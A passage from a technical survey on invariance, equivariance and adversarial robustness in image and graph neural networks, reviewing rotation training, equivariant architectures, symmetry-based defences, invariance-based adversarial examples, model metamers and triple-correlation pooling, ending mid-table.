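A network can also become more invariant through training. In *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) trained ordinary and group-convolutional networks on images rotated by random angles of up to θ degrees, then attacked upright test images with PGD. As θ increased from 0 to 180, the networks' predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under the PGD perturbations.

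Both kinds of network showed this effect. The group-convolutional networks were not invariant by design (the MNIST version, for example, ended in ordinary fully connected layers), so they too needed rotated training images to become nearly invariant.

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) found the same trend for shifts and on larger datasets. In its supplement, training an ordinary MNIST network on all rotations instead of none lowered its accuracy on upright digits under PGD with ε = 0.3 from about 65% to 20%. The average distance to the decision boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to below 4. An accuracy of 65% is high for a network without adversarial training, so the attack may have been weak, but the two networks still differed clearly. The padding experiment by Singla and colleagues also supports this trend for shifts.

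Kamath and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training with a larger ε made networks more robust to noise but lowered the share of predictions unchanged by random rotations.

For VGG16, a standard convolutional network, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 after several kinds of training. The rotations in this table are random, up to 180 degrees either way, and the attack is PGD with ten steps and ε = 8/255:

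| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Standard, with rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Adversarial, then standard with rotations | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| Standard with rotations, then adversarial | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
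| Standard with rotations, then curriculum | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 25 percentage points and accuracy under PGD by 12. Of the images it classified correctly, the network withstood the attack on 56% when trained without rotations (44.88 out of 80.08) and 60% when trained with them (32.79 out of 54.60). The network's main difficulty was therefore learning to classify images in every orientation while also training against noise.

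In the other direction, adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated images only from 33.99% to 33.07%. The loss of spatial robustness that Kamath and colleagues describe is clearer in the share of unchanged predictions than in accuracy.

Training in two stages failed because the network lost the robustness from the first stage during the second. The curriculum method in the last row widens the rotation range (120, 150 and then 180 degrees) and raises ε (2/255, 4/255 and then 8/255) each time the learning rate drops. It improved all three accuracies compared with adversarial training with rotations from the start. Running PGD with 100 steps instead of ten lowered accuracy by less than two points for the adversarially trained network and by less than half a point for the version with rotations, so the difference between them doesn't come from too few steps.

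### A model of the trade-off

Kamath and colleagues support their experiments with a simple model. In the 2021 version, the label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features has mean 2cₜy/√d and standard deviation 1, where the signs cₜ form a fixed pattern. A rotation shifts these d features cyclically and leaves x₀ in place, like the pixel at the centre of an image.

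Each of the d features is weak, but the sum Σcₜxₜ has mean 2√d·y and standard deviation √d, so its sign matches y about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 4/√d can reverse all the means. The d features then look exactly like those of the other class, and only x₀ still points to the right answer. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for any classifier,

accuracy under noise ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × accuracy under rotation.

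The two accuracies can both be high when p is high, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A classifier that returns the sign of x₀ has accuracy p in both tests, because rotation does not move x₀ and, for d > 16, the noise is too small to change its sign. For p = 0.95, it scores 95% on both, which is exactly what the inequality allows.

The conflict becomes severe only when p is close to ½. Then x₀ is nearly useless, and no classifier can reach much more than 50% accuracy under noise, even on unrotated images. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, which Tsipras and colleagues had already proved for a similar model. Kamath and colleagues apply that result separately to each rotated copy.

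The 2020 version has the same limitation. Its weak features come in pairs with opposite means, and a half turn swaps the members of each pair, which makes the weak features indicate the wrong class, as the noise attack does. The theorem implies that no classifier can exceed p in both tests, and classifying by the sign of x₀ again reaches p in both. Tramèr and Boneh's model, from the section on the costs of invariance, gives a stronger conflict because its spatial attack moves the one feature that noise can't reverse.

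### High accuracy without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report much better results for networks trained only on ordinary images. To test their theory, they built networks in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns. Their paper gives results for these fully equivariant networks, and the conference slides by Wang and colleagues add the matching ordinary networks. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where ε = 0.01 is about 2.6/255:

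| Network | Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | FGSM | 29.3% | 18.47% | 15.35% |
| Ordinary, 4 layers | PGD | 3.03% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Equivariant, 4 layers | FGSM | 65.7% | 47.1% | 38.0% |
| Equivariant, 4 layers | PGD | 52.2% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, 10 layers | FGSM | 33.2% | 18.60% | 12.93% |
| Ordinary, 10 layers | PGD | 11.0% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
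| Equivariant, 10 layers | FGSM | 73.01% | 60.23% | 44.93% |
| Equivariant, 10 layers | PGD | 64.96% | 37.80% | 12.46% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to equivariance and argue that it compounds with depth, whereas depth often makes ordinary networks more vulnerable. But in their results at ε = 0.01, the ordinary network also became more robust with depth, with its accuracy under PGD rising from 3.03% to 11.0%.

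The main proposed designs use equivariant layers only in the early part of the network. The parallel design replaces the first layer with separate branches and concatenates their outputs. One branch is ordinary, one is rotation-equivariant and, in some versions, a third processes the image at several sizes. With ten layers and all three branches, this network reached 75.08% accuracy under FGSM and 64.82% under PGD at ε = 0.01. On CIFAR-100, it reached 29.62% under PGD, compared with 24.72% with only the rotation branch added, 21.34% with only the scale branch added and 2.49% for the ordinary network. At ε = 0.04, the three-branch network fell to 6.04%.

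These results make equivariance an unlikely cause of the robustness. The parallel network contains an ordinary branch and ordinary later layers, so it isn't equivariant to rotations as a whole and the theorems about equivariant networks don't apply to it. Yet at ε = 0.01 it did as well as the fully equivariant network. Combining the same three branches with a weighted sum instead of concatenation removed most of the robustness, as did placing the equivariant layers one after another. Equivariance alone would not explain why the way of combining the branches matters so much. At larger ε, both versions fell below 15% under FGSM and close to zero under PGD.

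### Comparison with adversarial training

An appendix compares the ten-layer equivariant network with an ordinary network that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially with PGD:

| Network | Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | FGSM | 66.1% | 57.3% |
| Equivariant, no adversarial training | FGSM | 67.09% | 60.23% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | PGD | 54.0% | 42.1% |
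| Equivariant, no adversarial training | PGD | 52.37% | 37.80% |

The equivariant network did better under FGSM, the one-step attack, and worse under PGD, the stronger one. At ε = 0.05, switching from FGSM to PGD lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 15 for the adversarially trained network. An even stronger attack might widen the gap.

The ten RobustBench models mentioned in the first section reached 43.21% to 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (about 0.031). If the equivariant network kept its 52.37% accuracy at 0.03 under AutoAttack, it would match some of these models, which would be remarkable for a ten-layer network with ordinary training.

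Wang and colleagues don't report an AutoAttack test, the number of PGD steps or the accuracy on unaltered images. Their own adversarially trained network reached 54.0% accuracy under attack, while Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% on theirs, using 20 steps of PGD and a slightly larger ε. Better training or a weaker attack could explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues also report that, for one image, the parallel network tolerates perturbations up to ε = 0.44, which is hard to reconcile with an effective attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this limit can move every pixel into the range from 0.44 to 0.56, which leaves an almost uniformly grey image. A network can hardly classify such an image reliably, so the attack probably didn't find the worst perturbation of that size.

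### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Wang and colleagues attacked these images too. These are the average accuracies over all the corruptions:

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
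| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weighted sum | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One after another | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rotation branch still helped at the smallest ε, but no network reached 1% accuracy at ε = 0.03. The network with rotation and scale branches did worse than the ordinary one, although it had been the best of these designs on uncorrupted images.

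The corruptions themselves can't easily explain such a collapse, because altered brightness would have to ruin the robustness of the network with both branches but not that of the ordinary network. On images with altered brightness, the network with both branches fell from 64.82% to 8.38%. The ordinary network reached 14.79%, more than the 11.0% it reached under PGD on uncorrupted images.

It seems more likely that the two sets of results come from different attack settings or different versions of the networks. The paper doesn't name the attack or the network depth used for the corrupted images. If those tests used a stronger attack, the low figures would be the better guide to the networks' true robustness. Running the same attack with the same settings on both sets of images would help settle this.

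### CLEVER and the gradient theorems

Wang and colleagues explain their results with two theorems about gradients. The first, shown earlier, is that the gradient's length is constant along an orbit if the group preserves lengths. They infer from this that equivariant networks have tighter robustness bounds according to CLEVER, a measure that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, although a constant length can still be large.

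CLEVER is based on the formula

safe radius = min over rival classes of margin / L,

where L is the largest length of the margin's gradient within a chosen distance of the input, and the formula holds for radii up to that distance. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the length to use is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If L is known, this radius is a certificate. CLEVER instead samples gradients at random points near the input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum, so the result is only an estimate.

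If the margin is 2 and the estimate of L is 50, CLEVER gives a radius of 0.04. But if the sampling missed a small region where the gradient has length 200, the formula guarantees only 0.01. Reusing the estimate for rotated copies of the image doesn't make it more reliable.

The proof of the first theorem also wrongly equates L with the length of the gradient at the input, when the gradient may be longer elsewhere in the neighbourhood. For example, with K = 1,000, the function sin(K|x|²) from the section on equivariance theorems has zero gradient at an input where |x| is close to 1 and the sine equals 1. The radius would therefore be infinite, although the decision boundary is only about 0.0008 away.

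According to the second theorem, the gradient changes far less when the input moves along its orbit than when it moves off it. The function |x|² is a counterexample. It is invariant to all rotations and its gradient is 2x, so moving the input by δ changes the gradient by 2δ whether the move is along the orbit or off it. The theorem fails because an invariant function's gradient rotates with the input as the input moves along its orbit.

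The second theorem would not help for the networks in the experiments even if it were true. An image's orbit under quarter turns is a set of separate images, so every small perturbation moves the input off its orbit. Wang and colleagues write in their proof that symmetry does not bound how the gradient varies in directions off the orbit. The conclusion in the slides is nonetheless that the network suppresses adversarial sensitivity.

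For changes of scale, which don't preserve lengths, they argue that averaging over several sizes smooths the gradient. Averaging can smooth the gradient, but it can also shrink the margin. They give no CLEVER scores for their networks, so the experiments don't test the claim about tighter bounds.

### Flipping and inverting the image

Other researchers have used a network's lack of symmetry as a defence. Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, observes that flipping an adversarial image horizontally often restores its correct label. The simplest version of the defence therefore flips every image before classifying it.

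Lindqvist tested the flip defence with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against PGD with 100 steps and a randomly chosen target class. The attacker didn't know that the defence flips the image. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 0.00% without the defence and 73.24% with it, close to the 77.26% on unaltered images. Under the Square Attack, which changes square blocks of pixels at random and needs no gradients, accuracy was 47.5% at ε = 0.05. Large blocks may disturb the flipped image more than a fine gradient-based pattern does.

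The defence works only because the network isn't invariant to flips. If it were, the flipped adversarial image would get the same wrong label as the unflipped one. Building the symmetry into the architecture, as Wang and colleagues recommend for rotations, would make this defence useless.

An attacker who knows about the flip can easily defeat this version. Let g be the flip and f the network, so that the defence returns f(gx). The attacker finds a perturbation δ that fools f on the flipped image gx and adds gδ to the original. The defence then computes

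f(g(x + gδ)) = f(gx + δ),

which gives the wrong label. Flipping doesn't change the size of the perturbation, so the defended network is exactly as robust on an image as the undefended one is on its mirror image.

Against attackers who know the defence, Lindqvist uses a group of four transformations: leaving the image alone, flipping it, inverting its brightness (replacing each pixel value v by 1 − v) and doing both. Applying any of them twice restores the original image, and they can be combined in any order. The defence classifies all four versions and returns a label on which at least two agree, as Lindqvist (2023) summarises in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*.

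If an attacker first transforms the image with a member of the group, the vote is still over the same four versions, in a different order. The vote therefore turns a network that isn't invariant into an invariant classifier, apart from how ties are handled. But this invariance doesn't rule out small adversarial perturbations.

Lindqvist reports near-normal accuracy even against attackers who know about the vote, and argues that these attacks fail because the network's outputs for the four versions conflict, which misleads the attack's search. This would make a successful perturbation hard to find, but it does not imply that none exists.

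A rough calculation suggests that such perturbations may not need to be much larger. Suppose the network is linear near each version of the image, and the gradients of the four margins, expressed in the coordinates of the original image, are perpendicular and have length L. Lowering one margin by m takes a perturbation of ℓ₂ length m/L. Lowering all four by m takes four perpendicular perturbations of that length, whose sum has length √4 · m/L, twice as much. In Lindqvist's tests, the undefended network's accuracy was 4.32% at an ℓ₂ limit of 1 and 0.19% at a limit of 2. Doubling these limits suggests that an attack on all four versions together might need a limit of about 2 to 4 to succeed.

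The attacker could look for this perturbation by running PGD on the sum of the four losses. Flipping and inversion are differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients for every version. A convincing test would run this attack with many steps and random starts, and increase ε until accuracy reached zero. It should also check that each attack works on the undefended network. In Lindqvist's table for the flip defence, one version of Auto-PGD left the undefended network with 37.9% accuracy at an ℓ₂ limit of 3, while ordinary PGD left it with 0.03%, so that version of Auto-PGD was clearly not working properly.

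The 2023 paper applies the same idea to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The output of such a model changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient and attackers must search for adversarial examples in other ways. In the best case on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the four-version vote correctly classified over 95% of adversarial examples from an attacker who knew the defence, compared with none for the models without it.

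Some of these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The resulting examples lie just past the decision boundary, where a slightly different model often classifies them correctly. Perturbations that go a little further past the boundary might be much harder to undo, so accuracy on these minimal examples probably overstates the defence's robustness.

### Restoring equivariance in an attacked image

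Mao and colleagues proposed a related defence in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023). They don't vote over transformed copies. Instead, they adjust the input so that the network treats its transformed copies more consistently. In simplified form, the defence looks for a small correction r that minimises

E(x + r) = Σ ‖F(g(x + r)) − gF(x + r)‖²,

where F gives the network's internal features and the sum runs over a set of transformations g. It then classifies x + r. The idea is that natural images have roughly equivariant features and that an attack disturbs this pattern. They reported better robustness in classifying images and in outlining the objects in them.

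This defence also needs a network that is only approximately equivariant. If F were exactly equivariant, E would be zero for every input, including adversarial ones, and the defence would have nothing to correct. An attacker who knows the defence can maximise the classification loss minus a multiple of E. This favours adversarial images whose features are already consistent, leaving the defence little to correct.

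In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested a range of defences that adapt the input or the network at test time, using attacks that took the adaptation into account. None of the defences made the underlying network significantly more robust, and some made it less robust while also requiring more computation. A fair test of Mao and colleagues' later method must therefore compare the network with and without the correction, using an attack that accounts for both the correction and the network. Croce and colleagues' study predates that method, so it doesn't show that the method fails.

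## Experiments on models that ignore changes that matter

The attacks in the previous section change a network's prediction while the right answer stays the same. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same output for two inputs that need different answers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an invariance-based adversarial example for an input x as an input x* with

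F(x*) = F(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where F is the network's output and o is the oracle, which is whatever decides the right answer (for images, usually people).

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define F as the predicted class and add two conditions. The input x* must lie within distance ε of x, and the oracle must assign x* to a class instead of rejecting it as meaningless. Without the distance limit, attacks would be trivial, because any 3 that a network misreads as an 8 would be an invariance-based adversarial example for every 8 that the network gets right.

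### A linear example

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that, for a linear map, the two kinds of failure depend on different properties of the matrix. The largest singular value limits how sensitive the output is, while the kernel and the smallest singular values determine which changes the map ignores.

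Suppose the correct answer for the earlier three-pixel example, where W has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), is the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃. This sum is −0.1 at (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) and 0.5 at (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), so the two inputs have different correct answers. But they differ by a vector in the kernel of W, so any network with W as its first layer gives them the same output and gets one of them wrong.

Halving W halves its largest singular value but leaves the kernel the same. Adding a third neuron with weights (½, ½, −½) removes the kernel but leaves the largest singular value at √3. Reducing a network's sensitivity and making it respond to changes it ignores are therefore separate problems.

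The 2019 paper also gives a nonlinear example with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must decide which sphere a point lies on, but it computes the point's length from only 490 coordinates. It is almost perfectly accurate on random points. An attacker can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer sphere by increasing the ten ignored coordinates, without changing the prediction. For a typical point, this takes a move of about 0.7. Ordinary attacks that stay on the same sphere work only on points that start on the outer sphere, so testing with one kind of attack misses half of the failures.

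### Swapping the content of an image

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues studied the problem with an invertible network, which turns an image of d values into d outputs and can recover the image from them. The first C outputs, z_s, are the scores for the C classes, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of two standard classifiers, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

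The attack takes z_s from one image and z_n from another, and runs the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The resulting image looks like the second image but has exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ordinary networks have the same weakness. Using 3,000 gradient steps per image, the researchers approximately matched the scores of different images on a ResNet.

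The invertible network has a group of input symmetries that we can write down completely. For any vector v with d − C entries, let

T_v(x) = F⁻¹(F(x) + (0, v)).

Applying T_w and then T_v gives T_(v+w), so these maps form a group. The orbit of x contains every input with the same scores as x, and the attack shows that a single orbit can contain images from different classes.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards the network for putting information about the label into z_s but doesn't penalise it for leaving the same information in z_n. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only z_n had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error rate of classification by the scores themselves.

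Their alternative, independence cross-entropy, trains the network against this second classifier:

min over θ, max over θ′ of [−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)].

Here θ contains the network's weights, θ′ those of the second classifier, and p and q are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the correct label y. The second classifier tries to read the label from z_n, and the network tries to prevent this. They prove that if z_n contains no information about the label, z_s keeps all the label information in the images even after certain changes in the data. (The theorem as printed refers to the information in the original images, but the proof covers only what the changed images still contain.)

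With this loss, the second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the scores had an error of 0.38%. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the second classifier could still predict most labels from z_n, and the theorem's assumption didn't hold. Even so, swapping z_n now changed a digit's style but not its identity.

They also trained networks on MNIST digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed that pixel at test time. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with the usual loss and 34.7% with the new one. When the background texture revealed the class instead, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper's headline improvements are larger, up to 38 percentage points, but they are measured against a ResNet rather than the same architecture.

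### Attacks within the norm ball

The swapped images can be any distance from the original. Tramèr and colleagues show that the same failure also occurs within the small distance ε over which defences try to keep the prediction constant.

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if every input of x's class is closer to x than any input of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned. For example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph changed the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 19, but after random noise of the same size was added instead, the image still showed a goldfinch.

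Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. If a model's prediction is constant up to some ε > ε*, the model gives that nearest input the wrong label. If the prediction is constant only up to ε*, the model may still fail on inputs of x's own class that lie farther away. No single radius rules out both failures. This limits what robustness within a norm ball can achieve, but a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would have neither problem.

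Constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance and one example of each class, one could classify any input correctly by finding the nearest example.

A simple case from the 2019 paper is a network that first rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white. Most pixels are already close to one of the two, so noise of almost 0.5 rarely changes the rounded image. But an attacker can fade a 1 and add faint strokes until people read it as a 4, and the original and altered images are still identical after rounding.

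#### The labelling study

To create such images automatically, the researchers rotate, shift, shear and resize training digits from other classes and look for the transformed digit closest to the target image. They then change the target image towards that digit. The procedure uses task symmetries to find a short path to another class, without using the models under test.

Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The attack that minimised the number of changed pixels altered about 26 of 784 pixels and changed the label people gave for 55% of 100 images. The ℓ∞ attack changed it for 21% of images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand, and 88% of these edits changed the label at ε = 0.4.

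Tramèr and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least 70% of people agree on a new label, but the figure of 55 probably uses a looser rule. They also report 34 images with the original label and 18 without agreement, which together with the 55 add up to 107. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100.

This table shows how often each model agreed with people on the successful images:

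| Model | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ₀ Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ₂ | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. However, the figures for ε = 0.3 come from only about 21 images, and the result also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images and on 54% of the images with few changed pixels, where two of the robust models agreed more often.

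A second experiment is more convincing because it varies only the training. Networks with the same architecture, adversarially trained with ε from 0 to 0.4, agreed with people less often as ε increased. The network trained with ε = 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD attacks of size 0.3, but it did worse than an undefended network on the invariance-based examples of the same size.

#### A certificate for the wrong answer

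Zhang and colleagues had certified that a network's accuracy on MNIST is at least 87% under changes of size up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically by that amount, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the alterations had changed the correct label of many of these images.

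The perturbations were large, but Tramèr and colleagues point to CIFAR-10 defences that aim to withstand perturbations of 32/255. That is four times the usual limit and can be enough to turn one class into another. They also cite a study in which noise of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A model can have too much invariance without losing accuracy on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an example in which the class z is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals z/2 and defines the right answer. Another, x₂, is almost unrelated to z in general, but equals z in most of the collected data only because those data are unusually tidy.

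Suppose x₂ equals z in 95% of the data. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is then 95% accurate, apart from errors in the labels, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its predictions. But a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, which changes the right answer. This classifier would get an excellent score on standard robustness tests at ε = 0.99, even though an attacker could make it wrong on every input. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is similar to x₂, because it helps to identify an 8 and is hard to change with small perturbations.

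If designers know that x₂ shouldn't matter, they can randomise it during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

Later attacks drop the distance limit. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse FGSM's usual aim and search for inputs that differ greatly from the original but get the same answer. They found that such inputs are spread widely through the input space. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), these examples transfer between architectures much less than ordinary adversarial examples do, and it is still unknown whether robustness to small perturbations also helps against them.

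### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people recognise inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a natural image. To make such an input, called a model metamer, they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network's activations in a chosen layer matched those for the natural image. All later layers then respond to the two in nearly the same way. They kept a metamer only if the network predicted the same class for it as for the natural image.

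People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten vision networks, people's accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper, and was close to chance for the last layers. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as they recognised natural images. Two speech networks showed the same pattern in a task with 793 words.

Metamers show that a network's level sets extend far beyond the inputs people would group together. Many metamers look like noise, so they don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of invariance-based adversarial examples, which requires the changed input to belong to another class. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so much of this invariance is specific to each network and not required by the task.

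*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that, of the changes Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training made metamers the most recognisable. On MNIST, however, adversarial training made networks ignore changes that matter. A network can improve on one test and get worse on the other because the MNIST attacks test whether the predicted class changes within a small distance, while metamers match the features inside the network at any distance.

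The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for a network's invariances without using gradients, and finds images much farther from the original than metamers. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. A metamer experiment therefore samples only some of a network's invariances, and these may not be typical.

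### What max pooling discards

There are two ways that building a symmetry group into a network can make it ignore changes that matter. The group may contain a transformation that isn't a symmetry of the task, such as a half turn in digit recognition. Even with the right group, the step that makes the network invariant may also discard differences that the group's transformations don't produce.

In the first section, the filter 5 2 / 0 1 gave the responses 5, 2, 1 and 0 in its four orientations on the image 1 0 / 0 0, and max pooling kept only the 5. A grey image with every pixel at 0.625 gives 5 in all four orientations, because the filter's entries add up to 8 and 8 × 0.625 = 5. Max pooling therefore returns 5 for both images, although no rotation turns one into the other.

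Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace max pooling with the triple correlation. If Θ(g) is the filter's response in orientation g, it is

T(g₁, g₂) = Σ Θ(g) Θ(gg₁) Θ(gg₂),

where the sum runs over all g in the group. Rotating the image only reorders the terms, so T is invariant.

For quarter turns, if g₁ is the rotation by 0 and g₂ is the rotation by one step, each term is the square of a response times the next response in the list. For 5, 2, 1, 0, the sum is 25·2 + 4·1 + 1·0 + 0·5 = 54. For the reversed order 5, 0, 1, 2, it is 25·0 + 0·1 + 1·2 + 4·5 = 22. Correlations of only two responses can't distinguish these lists, since they give 30, 12, 10 and 12 for both.

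The triple correlation T is a complete invariant, meaning that two lists have the same T only if a group element turns one into the other. The proof requires all Fourier coefficients of the list to be nonzero (or invertible, where they are matrices), a condition that noisy data almost always satisfy. No polynomial invariant of lower degree is complete.

#### Results and cost

The researchers compared both kinds of pooling in small networks with similar numbers of parameters. The triple correlation raised accuracy from 95.23% to 96.53% on MNIST digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and from 92.17% to 93.06% when the digits could also be reflected. On 3D objects, the gains were 1.84 and 3.49 percentage points.

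They then attacked the networks by searching for metamers, which are different images that produce the same output. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they adjusted random images until the layer before the final classifier gave the same output as it did for the digit. Every search on the network with the triple correlation ended at the original digit or a transformed copy of it, while the searches on the network with max pooling found unrelated images for every digit.

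The drawback of the triple correlation is its larger output. It keeps |G|(|G| + 1)/2 numbers per filter, which is 36 for eight rotations and 136 for 16 rotations and reflections, while max pooling keeps one. For rotations in the plane, the bispectrum, a related invariant, needs only |G| + 1 numbers.

Max pooling can keep this information if the network has enough filters. Cahill and colleagues proved that 2n generic filters are enough for n-dimensional inputs and a finite group of length-preserving transformations. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1,568 filters are enough.

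The triple correlation is complete only for each filter's list of responses. It treats the filters separately, so the layer can't distinguish two images whose responses differ only by a rotation of one filter's list. If the filters produce fewer responses than the image has pixels, the convolution also maps some different images to the same responses.

Completeness doesn't imply robustness to small perturbations either. T multiplies three responses, so reducing an image's brightness to a tenth reduces T to a thousandth. The outputs for different dark images can therefore be very close, and T is not bi-Lipschitz. Sanborn and Miolane report no attacks that limit the norm of the perturbation.

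### Graph networks

In a standard graph network, each node repeatedly combines messages from its neighbours, so the result doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. This also makes the network ignore some changes other than renumbering. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles. If all nodes start with the same features, they receive the same messages at every step, so the network can't tell the two graphs apart and would fail at deciding whether a graph is connected. Xu and colleagues note that, in general, such networks can't distinguish graphs that the 1-WL test can't distinguish. This test repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels.

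Xu and colleagues searched for metamers of six graph networks, meaning very different inputs that give nearly the same predictions. They found such inputs by changing the node features while keeping the edges fixed. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, the new features had a cosine similarity of 11.4% to the originals, but GCN, a standard graph network, gave 96.4% of nodes the same label as before. Nobody knows the right labels for these artificial features, so the result shows strong invariance but doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

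They found no structural metamers for GCN and one other network, and suggest that none exist. The ring and the triangles are a counterexample, at least when nodes have identical features. Their measure of structural similarity is based on the WL test, so it would rate the ring and the triangles as identical and miss this kind of metamer.

#### When the right answer is known

To show that a model is wrong to ignore a change, we need to know whether the change alters the right answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generate random graphs in which two nodes are linked with one known probability if they share a class and another if they don't. They can then calculate a node's most likely class after any change to its edges. A network is over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed.

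All the tested networks were over-robust, and over-robustness made up a considerable part of their apparent robustness. Many nodes have few neighbours, so an attacker allowed to change only a few edges can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Adding the known labels of other nodes to the prediction reduced over-robustness significantly without lowering accuracy or adversarial robustness.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, the most accurate classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. This is consistent with the trade-off of Tramèr and colleagues, which arises when a defence requires constant predictions within a fixed distance, whereas Gosch and colleagues require them only where the right answer stays the same.

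#### Training for too much invariance

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses a task whose right answer can always be computed. The network has to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes with the lowest total weight. The tree leaves out an edge exactly when that edge has the highest weight on some cycle.

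Attaching a new subgraph through a single edge creates no cycle through the old edges, so their labels stay the same, but attaching it through two edges can change them. Suppose the edge a–b is in the minimum spanning tree and has weight 5, and the new subgraph adds a path from a to b whose edges each have weight 1. The path and a–b form a cycle, and a–b drops out of the tree because it is the heaviest edge in that cycle.

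They trained a transformer to ignore subgraphs attached through one edge, using graphs of 16 nodes with attachments of the same size. They then measured how often it wrongly changed an old label after such an attachment, and how often it responded to two kinds of change that do alter the answer:

| Training | Wrong changes | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to new edge costs |
|---|---|---|---|
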